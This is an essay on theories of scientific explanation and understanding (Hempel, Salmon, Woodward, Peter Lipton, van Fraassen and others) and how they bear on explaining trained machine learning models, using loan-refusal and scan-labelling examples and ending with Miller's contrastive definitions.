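# What makes an explanation useful: the philosophy of scientific explanation and of interpretable machine learning

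## Explanation in science and explanation of a trained model

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. The people who build these models, rely on them or are affected by their outputs often ask for an explanation. Machine learning researchers have developed many techniques for providing one, but they do not agree on what an explanation has to achieve. Philosophers of science have argued about much the same question since the 1940s, using planets, infections and gases as examples.

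Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application and the applicant asks why. She might want to know what caused the output, that is, which entries on her form led to the refusal, and how. Perhaps the answer is her postcode. But she might want a justification, a reason that entitled the bank to turn her down, and her postcode wouldn't justify the refusal even if it caused it. Or she might be asking whether people with debts like hers really fail to repay more often, and why. The output could depend on her postcode because of some accident in old lending records, in which case an accurate account of the calculation would teach her nothing about repayment.

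Theories of scientific explanation deal with why things happen. People also speak of explaining a decision when they mean defending it, and of explaining how to bake a pie, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the main theories were never meant to cover those uses. Philosophers call the fact or behaviour that needs explaining the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. Carl Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used "explanandum" for either an event or the sentence that describes it. The output on this one application is one explanandum and the default rate among heavily indebted borrowers is another, and the facts that explain the default rate may have no bearing on the output.

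### Four accounts of scientific explanation

The modern debate starts with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which treats explaining as answering "why?" rather than only "what?" and proposes a strict form for the answer. The statement to be explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). Those statements must all be true, and at least one must be a law of nature that the derivation needs. For example, the position of Mars on a later date can be derived from Newton's laws, the masses of the sun and Mars, and the planet's present position and velocity, so these explain why Mars is there on that date. Such an explanation gives understanding by showing that anyone who knew the laws and the circumstances could have expected the event.

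A flagpole provides a counterexample to this account. Take a pole of height *h* with the sun at an angle *θ* above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*, and a ten-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a ten-metre shadow. That derivation explains the shadow's length. But the same law gives *h* = *s* × tan *θ*, so we can also derive the pole's height from its shadow, and hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall. (Bas van Fraassen imagined a tower whose owner built it to cast a shadow of a chosen length. Critics answered that the owner's wish, rather than the shadow, explains the tower's height.) A derivation can also include irrelevant facts. John Jones takes birth control pills regularly, and no man who does so becomes pregnant. It follows that Jones will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing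 to do with it.

Both faults matter for models. Anyone with a model's internal numbers and the application can derive "refuse" by arithmetic, with certainty, but that arithmetic would not give the applicant the explanation they lacked. A model's internal numbers are not laws of nature, as a defender of Hempel could point out, but the flagpole derivation does use a law and still fails as an explanation.

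Wesley Salmon, who invented the case of Jones and his pills, thought Hempel's account left out causation: the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon contrasted Hempel's aim of showing that people could have expected an event with his own aim of fitting the event into patterns that exist in the world whether or not anyone could have predicted it. His causal-mechanical account builds those patterns out of processes and interactions. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, whereas a change to the shape of a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps making it. Two processes interact when they meet and both come away changed, as colliding billiard balls do. On this account, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it and those that make it up. The account has trouble identifying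 which of these details are relevant. A billiard ball carries both momentum and a smear of chalk from the cue into a collision, and both are marks by Salmon's test, but only the momentum matters to where the balls go next. Christopher Hitchcock pressed this objection in 1995, and two years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Salmon conceded that the notion of a causal process could not capture relevance by itself.

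The unification account instead ties understanding to economy. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding when it reduces the number of independent assumptions people have to accept. Philip Kitcher recast the idea in terms of argument patterns. He held that good explanations belong to the system that derives the most phenomena by reusing the fewest and strictest patterns. This gives him a reason to deny that the flagpole's shadow explains its height. People already explain the sizes of things, from mountains to organisms, by how they came about and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding new conclusions, so Kitcher's system excludes it.

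Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, illustrates the difference between causal and unifying explanations with a boy holding a helium balloon on a plane about to take off. When the plane accelerated, the balloon moved forward. The causal explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, making it denser at the back, and the balloon, which has less inertia than the air it displaces, moves towards the thinner air in front. The unifying explanation cites Einstein's principle that acceleration is physically equivalent to a gravitational field. Helium balloons rise against gravity, so this one moves forward. Salmon held that neither explanation is better in itself and that practical considerations, such as what a small boy can follow, often decide which to give.

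Unification also has serious difficulties. Friedman's version requires counting assumptions, but Salmon points out that even Newton's law of gravitation can be split into separate laws for pairs of large bodies, pairs of small ones and mixed pairs, each with its own evidence. The count therefore depends on how the law is divided. Kitcher's version has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. Newtonian mechanics lets an astronomer derive the planets' future from their present, or their present from their future, by the same pattern and from the same sort of premises, but most people would call only the derivation of the future from the present an explanation.

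James Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that an explanatory relationship describes how the explanandum would change if someone intervened on something else. An intervention must set a variable *X* from outside, so that if *Y* changes too, it changes only because *X* did. Woodward's example is a barometer, whose reading is correlated with the coming of storms because air pressure drives both. If someone chose readings with a random number generator and fixed the dial at each one with a nail, the correlation would disappear, so the reading does not explain the storms. The same test shows that a flagpole's length explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, since lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, while stretching the shadow with a second lamp leaves the pole unchanged. It also shows that Jones's pills do not explain why he fails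 to become pregnant, because he would fail to without them too. On this account, an explanation answers what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) calls "what if things had been different?" questions, and a better explanation answers more of them.

Strict laws are no longer necessary. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the height of a plant as

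*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*

where *X*₁ is the water it receives, *X*₂ the fertilizer and *U* the unknown sources of error. Nobody would call this a law of nature. It breaks down if a gardener pours a season's water on the plant on the last day. But if it correctly gives the change in height for some range of changes in water and fertilizer, it explains, shallowly, and a theory of plant physiology that held up under a wider range of changes would explain more deeply.

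Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causation to anything simpler, since an intervention is already a causal notion. He answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that the definition of an intervention on *X* mentions other causal links but never the link between *X* and *Y* that is in question, so an experimenter can use it without already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*. That seems good enough for work on models, where interventions are easy. The bank can lower the debt figure on the form, leave the rest alone and run the model again. It then learns how the output depends on the form, but not whether a smaller debt would make the applicant more likely to repay.

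### What a trained neural network is

Many of the models that people find hardest to explain are neural networks, which are made of many small units that each do simple arithmetic. A unit in the loan model might receive two numbers, income and debt, both in thousands. It multiplies income by 0.5 and debt by −2, adds the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For an income of 30 and a debt of 12, the sum is 15 − 24 = −9, so the unit passes on 0. If the debt is 5 instead, it passes on 15 − 10 = 5. The multipliers 0.5 and −2 are called weights. A real network feeds the results of many such units through further layers of units to produce an output, and a large network has billions of weights.

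A training program sets a neural network's weights, usually starting from random values. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network is then a fixed mathematical function. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given parameters fixed by earlier measurements. This definition covers both Newton's law of gravitation and a neural network, and the paper argues that the two sorts of model differ only in size.

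Researchers who have a network in hand know its every weight. They can compute its output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly, and set any internal value to whatever they like, which is more than a biologist can do with a cell. Yet the network is so large that they still do not understand how it does what it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this situation as strange. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people can compute its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them.

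The loan unit shows part of the reason. When the applicant's income rises from 30 to 40, the unit's result doubles from 5 to 10 if the debt is 5, but stays at 0 if the debt is 12, since 20 − 24 is still negative. The weight on income is 0.5 in both cases, so the effect of income can't be worked out from that weight alone. That effect depends on the rest of the form and, in a full network, on the other units. The numbers also have to be interpreted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not its single units or weights, and that researchers have to posit these variables and then search for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

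A third obstacle would remain even for someone with unlimited patience, because a complete record of a process can still omit something relevant to explaining its result. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and nobody can trace them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a trace that accounted for the gas's final pressure collision by collision would omit the fact that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same pressure. Temperature and volume capture that fact. A complete record of the multiplications behind one refusal has the same gap as the trace. The applicant could read all of it without learning which changes to her form would have altered the output and which would have left it at "refuse".

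### What people offer as explanations of a model

Since the weights will not do, people offer something smaller. The common kinds look like this in the loan case:

- A feature attribution gives each entry on the form a score for its importance to the output, perhaps a large one for debt and a small one for income.
- A simple surrogate model is a short set of rules, or some other small model, that an analyst fits to the opaque model's outputs and then reads in its place.
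- Similar examples are earlier applications that resemble this one, shown together with their outcomes.
- A text explanation states reasons in ordinary language ("your debts are high for your income"), and a person, a template or a language model may have written it.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, researchers claim, carries out a given task, such as comparing debt with income.

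Most of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate step produces after training. The alternative, which Gambhir and colleagues call intrinsic, is to design the model so that people can read it from the start, for instance as a shallow tree of yes-or-no questions. The form of a post-hoc explanation doesn't guarantee that it is right. A surrogate can match the opaque model's output on every application the analyst tried while computing it differently, and a text can satisfy the applicant while leaving out the postcode that decided her case.

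Two authors named Lipton have shaped much of the discussion of how to judge these explanations. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, wrote about why-questions and about inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, best explain the evidence. He also set out tests that any account of understanding should pass. Zachary Lipton is a machine learning researcher whose paper "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" separates the several things people mean when they call a model interpretable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Peter Lipton for the view that a scientific explanation answers a why-question and Zachary Lipton for an overview of earlier interpretability research. The two are easy to confuse there because the text calls both "Lipton".

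## Understanding: what Peter Lipton says an explanation gives

Saying that an explanation gives understanding, as most people would, is nearly empty unless we also say what understanding is. In *What Good Is an Explanation?* (2001), Peter Lipton compares it to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. He asks what people have when they understand why something happened, beyond knowing that it happened. He begins with three ordinary features of explaining and rejects any account of understanding that can't allow for all three.

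### Three tests

Knowing that something is true is different from understanding why. Nearly everyone knows that the sky is sometimes blue, but few understand why. Someone who asks "why?" usually knows the fact already, so a good answer must give them something more.

An explanation can also work when nobody has explained the explanation itself. For example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes exactly as long to spin once on its axis as it takes to orbit the earth. A parent who tells a child this has explained something, even if the parent has no idea why the two periods match. Peter Lipton calls the chain of further why-questions the why-regress. He argues that it does no harm, because an explanation can help us understand something even if we don't understand why the explanation itself is true.

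Finally, the fact being explained may be essential evidence for its own explanation. The speed at which a galaxy is moving away from the earth explains why its light is redder than it would otherwise be (its red shift), and the red shift is part of an astronomer's evidence for that speed. Peter Lipton gives the everyday example of finding a teddy bear in pieces on the living-room floor. He infers that Rex has misbehaved again, which explains the mess, although the mess is the only direct evidence of the misbehaviour. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. Explanation and evidence can run in opposite directions without circularity, because explaining something is different from being evidence for it.

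### Five conceptions of understanding

Peter Lipton then puts five conceptions of understanding through the tests. On the reason conception, people understand why something occurred when they have a good reason to believe that it did occur. On the familiarity conception, they understand it when an explanation relates something strange to things they already know well. The unification conception says that they understand a phenomenon when they see how it fits with others into one pattern, and the necessity conception that they understand it when they see that it had to happen. On the causal conception, they understand it when they have information about its causes. His verdicts on whether each conception passes are these:

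| Test | Reason | Familiarity | Unification | Necessity | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that differs from understanding why | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unexplained explanation can work | No | No | Maybe | No | Yes |
| An explanation can be self-evidencing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of the verdicts are firmer than the arguments he gives for them.

The case against the reason conception is strongest on the first test. If an honest and expert computer adviser tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented, you have an excellent reason to believe it, but you still don't know why it happened. The other two failures depend on how reasons work. If a claim can support another only when something supports it in turn, an explanation would have to be explained before it could explain anything, because this conception equates supporting a claim with explaining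 it. Philosophers who think that some beliefs need no support could avoid that conclusion. The conception also fails to allow for self-evidencing explanations, because if the red shift is our reason for believing in the recession, the recession can't also be our reason for believing in the red shift. Peter Lipton claims only that the conception "may fail" the three tests.

Lipton cites Hempel for the reason conception, but Hempel's own view was more careful. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel says that someone who asks why may want either an explanation or evidence. If a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and someone asks why it should, they are asking for the forecaster's evidence. Hempel held that a good explanation always supplies grounds for believing that the explanandum occurred, but that good grounds often explain nothing. For example,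 measurements can establish that the direction of the earth's magnetic field varies over the day without explaining the variation.

Hempel also accepted self-evidencing explanations. For example, the dark lines in a star's spectrum may be the only evidence that its atmosphere contains the elements that explain them. It would be circular to use those elements to prove that the lines exist, but anyone who asks why the lines are there already accepts that they exist. His account also doesn't require scientists to explain a law before they use it. So it appears to pass all three tests, yet it still counts a shadow as explaining the height of a flagpole. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a conception of explanation is right, including the causal one, though failing them can rule one out.

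Familiarity does well on the first test, because people can know a thing and still find it strange. It also fits the way surprise prompts questions. Most people never wonder why the moon always shows us the same face, perhaps because they suppose that it doesn't spin. Once they learn that its spin exactly matches its orbit, they want to know why. The why-regress is a problem for familiarity, because if only familiar things explain, and familiar things are the ones we understand, then nothing we fail to understand could explain anything. The "No" on self-evidencing explanations is harder to justify. Peter Lipton calls the matter "unclear", since it would be odd for something surprising to be essential evidence for something familiar. But his own dog example seems to be such a case, because Rex's bad behaviour is a familiar type of event and the surprising mess is the evidence that it has happened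 again.

The "No" for necessity under the why-regress has a similar weakness. He writes that the conception fails *if* only something necessary can make something else necessary, or if we must already know that the first thing is necessary. The moon example suggests that neither condition holds. Given that the moon's two periods match, the same side has to face us, and we can see this without supposing that the periods had to match. A "Maybe" would fit his argument better, and he gives unification a "Maybe" for much the same reason. A pattern can unify a phenomenon with others even when we know of no wider pattern that includes the first, though one might think that a unifying pattern is something we already understand.

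The remaining conception, causation, does pass all three tests. We can know that something happened without knowing its cause, and we can know its cause without knowing what caused the cause. An effect can also be our main evidence for its cause. The causal conception also makes understanding less mysterious, because understanding an event then requires only more knowledge of an ordinary kind, knowledge of its causes.

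### Where the causal conception struggles

Peter Lipton prefers the causal conception but admits three difficulties with it. One is that philosophers have no generally accepted account of causation. He replies that the why-regress has already shown that something can explain without itself being explained, and that the central notions of the other four conceptions are no clearer than causation.

The second difficulty is that some explanations aren't causal. Most explanations in mathematics and philosophy aren't, and Peter Lipton describes a physical case as well. Someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air with a lot of spin, and a photograph taken as they fall shows many more sticks near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways of being nearly horizontal. A stick with its midpoint fixed can point in any direction around a horizontal circle, but it can be vertical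 in only two ways, up or down. The directions in which a stick can point form a sphere, and if all of them are equally likely, the share of sticks within an angle *α* of the horizontal is sin *α*, while the share within *α* of the vertical is 1 − cos *α*. For 30 degrees these are 50 per cent and about 13 per cent. The throw has to cause enough tumbling that no direction is favoured, but the geometry, which isn't a cause, explains why more sticks are near the horizontal. Lipton concedes that causation can't account for every explanation. He points out that the five conceptions don't exclude one another, and thinks unification is a promising way to account for what causation leaves out.

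The last difficulty Peter Lipton raises is that most causes explain nothing to the person asking. A student who hasn't handed in an essay can truthfully trace the failure back to the Big Bang, but that wouldn't tell the supervisor what they want to know. The random numbers that started a loan model's training are likewise among the causes of its refusing an applicant, but they would hardly ever answer the applicant's question. Lipton thinks a closer account of what the asker wants to know, especially the alternative they have in mind, can show which causes explain.

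### Why causes explain and effects do not

A galaxy's recession explains its red shift, but the red shift doesn't explain the recession. Peter Lipton asks why explanation runs only from cause to effect. Usefulness can't be the reason, because knowing a thing's effects is useful too. Effects can even tell us more than causes do about what a thing is. Calling arsenic poisonous, for example, describes what happens to people who eat it, not where it came from.

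Saying that causes *bring about* what they explain doesn't show why an event's causes explain it and its effects don't. "Bring about" may just mean "cause", in which case the answer is as empty as the one about opium. If it means something stronger, a kind of metaphysical glue between an event and its cause, the same glue would also join the event to its effects. Some explanatory causes are also absences. If I eat my campfire dinner with a stick because I forgot to pack a spoon, it is hard to see what could glue the missing spoon to the stick.

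Peter Lipton prefers to say that causes explain because they can make the difference between a thing's happening and its not happening. Someone could in principle have prevented an event by changing its causes, but not by changing its effects. Woodward's nailed barometer fits this well, since moving the dial doesn't change the weather. Nobody can change a galaxy's speed, but that speed still makes the difference between this much red shift and some other amount.

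He is "far from confident" of the proposal but offers some points in its favour. Handles matter so much in practical life that an interest in them could easily grow beyond any practical need, as a habit of saving useful things can turn into stamp collecting. The proposal also accounts for our mixed feelings about some causes. When a fox kills a rabbit, the fox's position just beforehand is one of the causes, but if the area is full of foxes, another would probably have caught the rabbit anyway. The large fox population made the difference and seems the better explanation. He admits that people still give the actual fox some credit, and suggests that a cause may have to make a difference to explain *why* the rabbit died but not to explain *how*.

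How an explanation describes a cause also matters. Suppose that decayed insulation started a fire, and that page 17 of the accident report mentions the decay. "The event on page 17 caused the fire" is true but unhelpful, because sound insulation would have prevented the fire, while leaving the decay out of the report would not have. Saying that component 4,211 of a network caused a refusal also identifies a cause, but it is unhelpful in the same way unless the speaker adds what about that component mattered.

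Explaining is also a way of finding causes. Peter Lipton thinks scientists often arrive at their beliefs by inference to the best explanation, rather than settling their beliefs first and then using them to explain things. In a self-evidencing explanation, the thing explained is evidence for the hypothesis that explains it. Inference to the best explanation adds that it is evidence *because* the hypothesis would explain it. Lipton also suggests that people are so attached to explaining partly because it helps them discover causes, much as polar bears have white fur because it hid their ancestors. That would be a causal explanation of why people explain. The idea is attractive, but he offers no evidence about how the habit arose.

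### Understanding without explanation

Peter Lipton later tied understanding less closely to explanation in "Understanding without Explanation", a chapter published in 2009, after his death, in a volume on scientific understanding edited by de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner. He identifies understanding with the knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility or unification that an explanation gives us, so we can understand without an explanation if we can get that knowledge some other way.

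Lipton's example of knowing causes without an explanation is someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see what makes planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, but can't put it into words. He thinks an explanation has to be explicit, so this person understands without having one. His example for knowledge of necessity is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. From this contradiction we learn that acceleration can't depend on mass, without learning directly why.

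To illustrate possibility, Lipton imagines a rigged boxing match in which Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to lose in the tenth round. Able knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. The fix didn't cause Able's win, but knowing about it helps us understand why he won, because he would have won even without the lucky punch. His example of unification is that scientists trained on standard worked problems learn to see new problems as similar, often without being able to say how. Elgin (2010), in a review of *Scientific Understanding*, gives a simpler example, in which people understand something about gravity once they see that the moon circling the earth and an apple dropping from a tree are two cases of one phenomenon.

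Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that these people understand something, but argues that explanation is the ideal against which we should judge their understanding. He claims that whenever someone understands a thing without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give the same understanding and more. Galileo's argument shows that mass doesn't determine acceleration, but someone who knows the correct explanation also knows what does. Someone who knows about both the fix and the punch understands Able's win better than someone who knows only about the fix. The other routes to understanding are also unreliable in a way that knowing a correct explanation is not. A doctor's reasonable but mistaken diagnosis, for example, would explain the symptoms if it were true, but she still misunderstands why the patient has them.

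Khalifa has a harder time with the orrery. He argues that if explaining requires words, the person who can explain also knows which words describe the causes, and so knows more. If it doesn't require words, the person with the orrery may have an explanation after all. He illustrates the first option with someone who gives a running commentary while using the orrery. That person does understand more, but only because Khalifa has added an explanation to everything the orrery provides. It doesn't follow that a listener would get from the commentary alone what they would get from handling the model. Khalifa acknowledges that his examples aren't conclusive and says he means to shift the burden of proof.

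Strevens (2013) takes a stricter view in *No Understanding without Explanation*. He argues that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and that people can grasp explanations they can't articulate. On this view, the person with the orrery has an explanation but can't put it into words. Strevens also thinks that knowing an explanation isn't enough for understanding. A student may learn from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws without knowing how the derivation goes. Strevens says that this student doesn't understand Kepler's laws, whereas Khalifa would say that the student has some understanding and could have more.

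The dispute affects how we should describe people who work with opaque models. A loan officer who has used one for years might predict its outputs very well without being able to say how she does it. If she has real information about what the outputs depend on, she has understanding on Peter Lipton's later view, and Khalifa can agree while holding that a good explanation would improve her understanding. She would still fall short of the standard for scientific understanding. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that tacit understanding may let people predict and handle a thing, but scientists also have to make their understanding explicit.

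### Reasons to trust an output

People often want an explanation of a model's output to give them a reason to trust it. Peter Lipton's first test suggests that this combines two separate requests, one for a reason to believe the output and one for an explanation of it. Say a hospital's model labels a scan "tumour". If the model has been right on 98 of 100 similar scans, the doctor has a good reason to believe the label, but that record doesn't explain the label, just as the computer adviser's word doesn't explain the fragmented disc. An explanation can also give the doctor a reason to trust the label less, for example if the model is responding to a stamp that one clinic puts on the scans of its sickest patients.

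Hempel's claim that a good explanation supplies grounds for believing its explanandum doesn't justify the demand. The explanandum here is that the model produced the label "tumour", which the doctor can see on her screen. She doubts whether the patient has a tumour. To infer that from the label, she needs to know that whatever the model responded to usually goes with tumours. She can learn what to check from an explanation, which is valuable, but she still has to check it. A certain kind of shadow can explain the label, and a study can show that such shadows usually mean tumours, even if nobody knows why training produced a model that responds to them.

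Self-evidencing explanations need the most care. The doctor might reason that the model must have detected a nodule in the left lung, since it would be unlikely to output "tumour" otherwise. She may be right, in which case the nodule explains the label. But if the label is her only evidence for the nodule, she can't cite the nodule as a further reason to believe the label. She could check the scan for a nodule, then blank out that part and run the model again to find out whether it relied on the nodule.

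## Contrast: why this output rather than that one

A doctor who asks why a model labelled a lung scan "tumour" may want to know why the label wasn't "cyst", or why a similar scan last week was labelled "clear" and this one wasn't. A nodule found only in this scan could explain why the two scans got different labels. But if cysts also show up as nodules, it won't explain why this scan was labelled "tumour" rather than "cyst".

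Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates the point with a famine in India. An Indian peasant may explain the famine by the drought, while someone from the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both are causes of the famine, but the two people are asking different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, when its food stores were just as low. The low stores explain why India, rather than other countries that also had a drought, has a famine. The alternative that follows "rather than" in such a question is called the foil.

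### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, points out that the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" changes depending on which word the speaker stresses. Someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why Adam didn't choose another fruit, while someone who stresses "eat" may want to know why he didn't hand it back to Eve. "He was hungry" answers only the second question.

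Van Fraassen therefore treats a why-question as having three parts,

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

where *P* is the topic (the fact the asker wants explained), *X* is the contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes *P*) and *R* is the relevance relation, which settles what kind of fact would count as an answer. To see what *R* does, imagine a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. That would normally be impudent, since the father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors. But if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is just the answer he needs. The topic is the same in both cases, and so is the alternative, that the light is off.

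An answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer claims that *P* is true, that everything else in *X* is false, that *A* is true, and that *A* is relevant in the way *R* requires. Whether there is an answer can depend on *X* alone. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. If someone who has just learned that everyone at his country club has had untreated syphilis asks why he has paresis and the other members don't, we have no answer.

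This tells us what someone is asking, but much less about which answers are good. *R* can even count witches' spells as relevant, because van Fraassen leaves the evaluation of answers to a later step, about which he says he is less confident. Adding a contrast class also doesn't explain why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. Van Fraassen considers Bengt Hannson's proposal that a good answer makes the topic more probable than the average member of the contrast class, and notes that the shadow passes this test. We still need to know how a cause can favour the fact over the foil.

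### Three models of "rather than"

Peter Lipton compares three answers. On the exclusion model, we explain the fact by itself and then add that, since it happened, the foil couldn't have. This model can't explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. It also makes the choice of foil irrelevant. Suppose Johnson won a race held at high altitude, which suits him and Williams but not Christie. The altitude can explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams, and the exclusion model can't account for this difference.

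David Lewis proposed that to explain why *E* rather than *F*, we should cite a cause of *E* that would not have been a cause of *F* if *F* had happened. He went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation wouldn't have been a cause of his going to Oxford. He also wanted to be among good friends, but he had them in both places, so that doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

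Lewis's test gives the wrong result if Oxford invited him too. The Monash invitation still wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes the test, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash. Smith's syphilis also passes even if Jones had syphilis, because Smith's infection would not have caused Jones's paresis. We might try to repair the test by asking about kinds of cause, so that an invitation explains the choice only if no invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. But that also rules out the good explanation in the original case, where only Monash invited him. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of his going to Oxford, even though Oxford sent none.

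On Peter Lipton's own difference model, we explain a contrast by citing a cause of the fact when there is no corresponding event in the case of the foil. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill's method for finding causes, which compares two cases that share every possible cause except one. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones had none, and the Monash invitation explains it if Oxford sent none. The models give these verdicts, assuming that Lewis couldn't visit both universities:

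| Proposed explanation | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion | Lewis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent one too | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The difference model gets all four right, but Peter Lipton says it is too simple as it stands, and he leaves five questions open:

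- How broadly or narrowly may we describe the cause when we look for something of the same type in the other case?
- What makes an absent event the corresponding one? Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford.
- What should we say when there is only one case? The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and no second thermometer comes into it.
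- Is absence enough, or must the missing event also be one that would have helped to cause the foil?
- What should we cite when several causes differ, especially if they pull in opposite directions?

His partial answer to the question about single cases is that we are really interested in what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed healthy, and that Jones stands in for that healthy Smith. The question of how Smith's past would have differed is too vague to answer on its own. Comparing Smith with Jones makes it manageable, because we hold fixed whatever the two have in common and look for the difference in the rest. We can do this without knowing everything they have in common.

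Contrastive explanations are useful for repairs. If my car is emitting black smoke, a complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes that also keep the engine running, and removing one of those might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves out those shared causes.

### Is the paresis case really a contrast?

Victor Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, objects that the paresis case combines two questions rather than contrasting one fact with a foil: why Smith got paresis rather than staying healthy, and why Jones stayed healthy rather than getting paresis. We answer them by applying the same generalisation twice, once to each man. To explain why Jones rather than Smith won an essay prize, however, we need to apply "the best essay wins" only once. Gijsbers calls the paresis case a "contrast of parallels" and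 argues that a real foil is always incompatible with the fact.

I think Gijsbers is right that these are different kinds of question, though Peter Lipton already partly agrees when he treats Jones as a stand-in for a healthy Smith. The objection matters less for the difference model's practical advice, because anyone who answers both of Gijsbers's questions will still say that Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't.

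Gijsbers also raises a difficulty for his own account. Few people with syphilis get paresis, so we might doubt that syphilis explains why Smith got paresis rather than staying healthy. Yet we might accept that syphilis explains why Smith got paresis rather than Jones, who couldn't have got it. The comparison would then be easier to explain than one of its parts, which shouldn't happen if explaining the comparison means explaining both parts. Gijsbers replies that both explanations are good, and describes how he would adjust his account if they weren't.

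Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, agrees with Peter Lipton that a foil, the alternative that did not happen, can make explaining easier. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation that nobody ever gives in practice.

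### From philosophy to machine learning

Tim Miller brought this work to the attention of machine learning researchers with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), a review for which he surveyed over 250 publications. He complained that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. His first major finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. He also found that people select one or two causes from very many, that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and that explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

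In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) then turned Peter Lipton's difference condition into a definition that could apply to a program. Like Gijsbers, he separates two kinds of question. A "counterfactual" question is about why a program gave one output rather than another for the same input. A "bi-factual" question is about why it gave this output here but a different one for some other input. In Miller's example, a program classifies small animals by their features. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. The legs and eyes help cause the output "bee", but they can't explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly", so a good answer mentions only the wings and the stinger.

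For the counterfactual question, his definition looks for a pair of settings of the same variables, one actual and one hypothetical. Roughly, the pair must meet five conditions:

1. The actual setting is at least part of a cause of the output.
2. The foil is false.
3. Some intervention on the model would make the hypothetical setting at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two settings have no value in common.
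5. The pair is as large as the other conditions allow.

To answer a bi-factual question, we don't need to imagine an intervention, because both outputs occurred and we can compare their causes directly. In either case, the definition identifies what caused the program's output, not why the animal is a bee.

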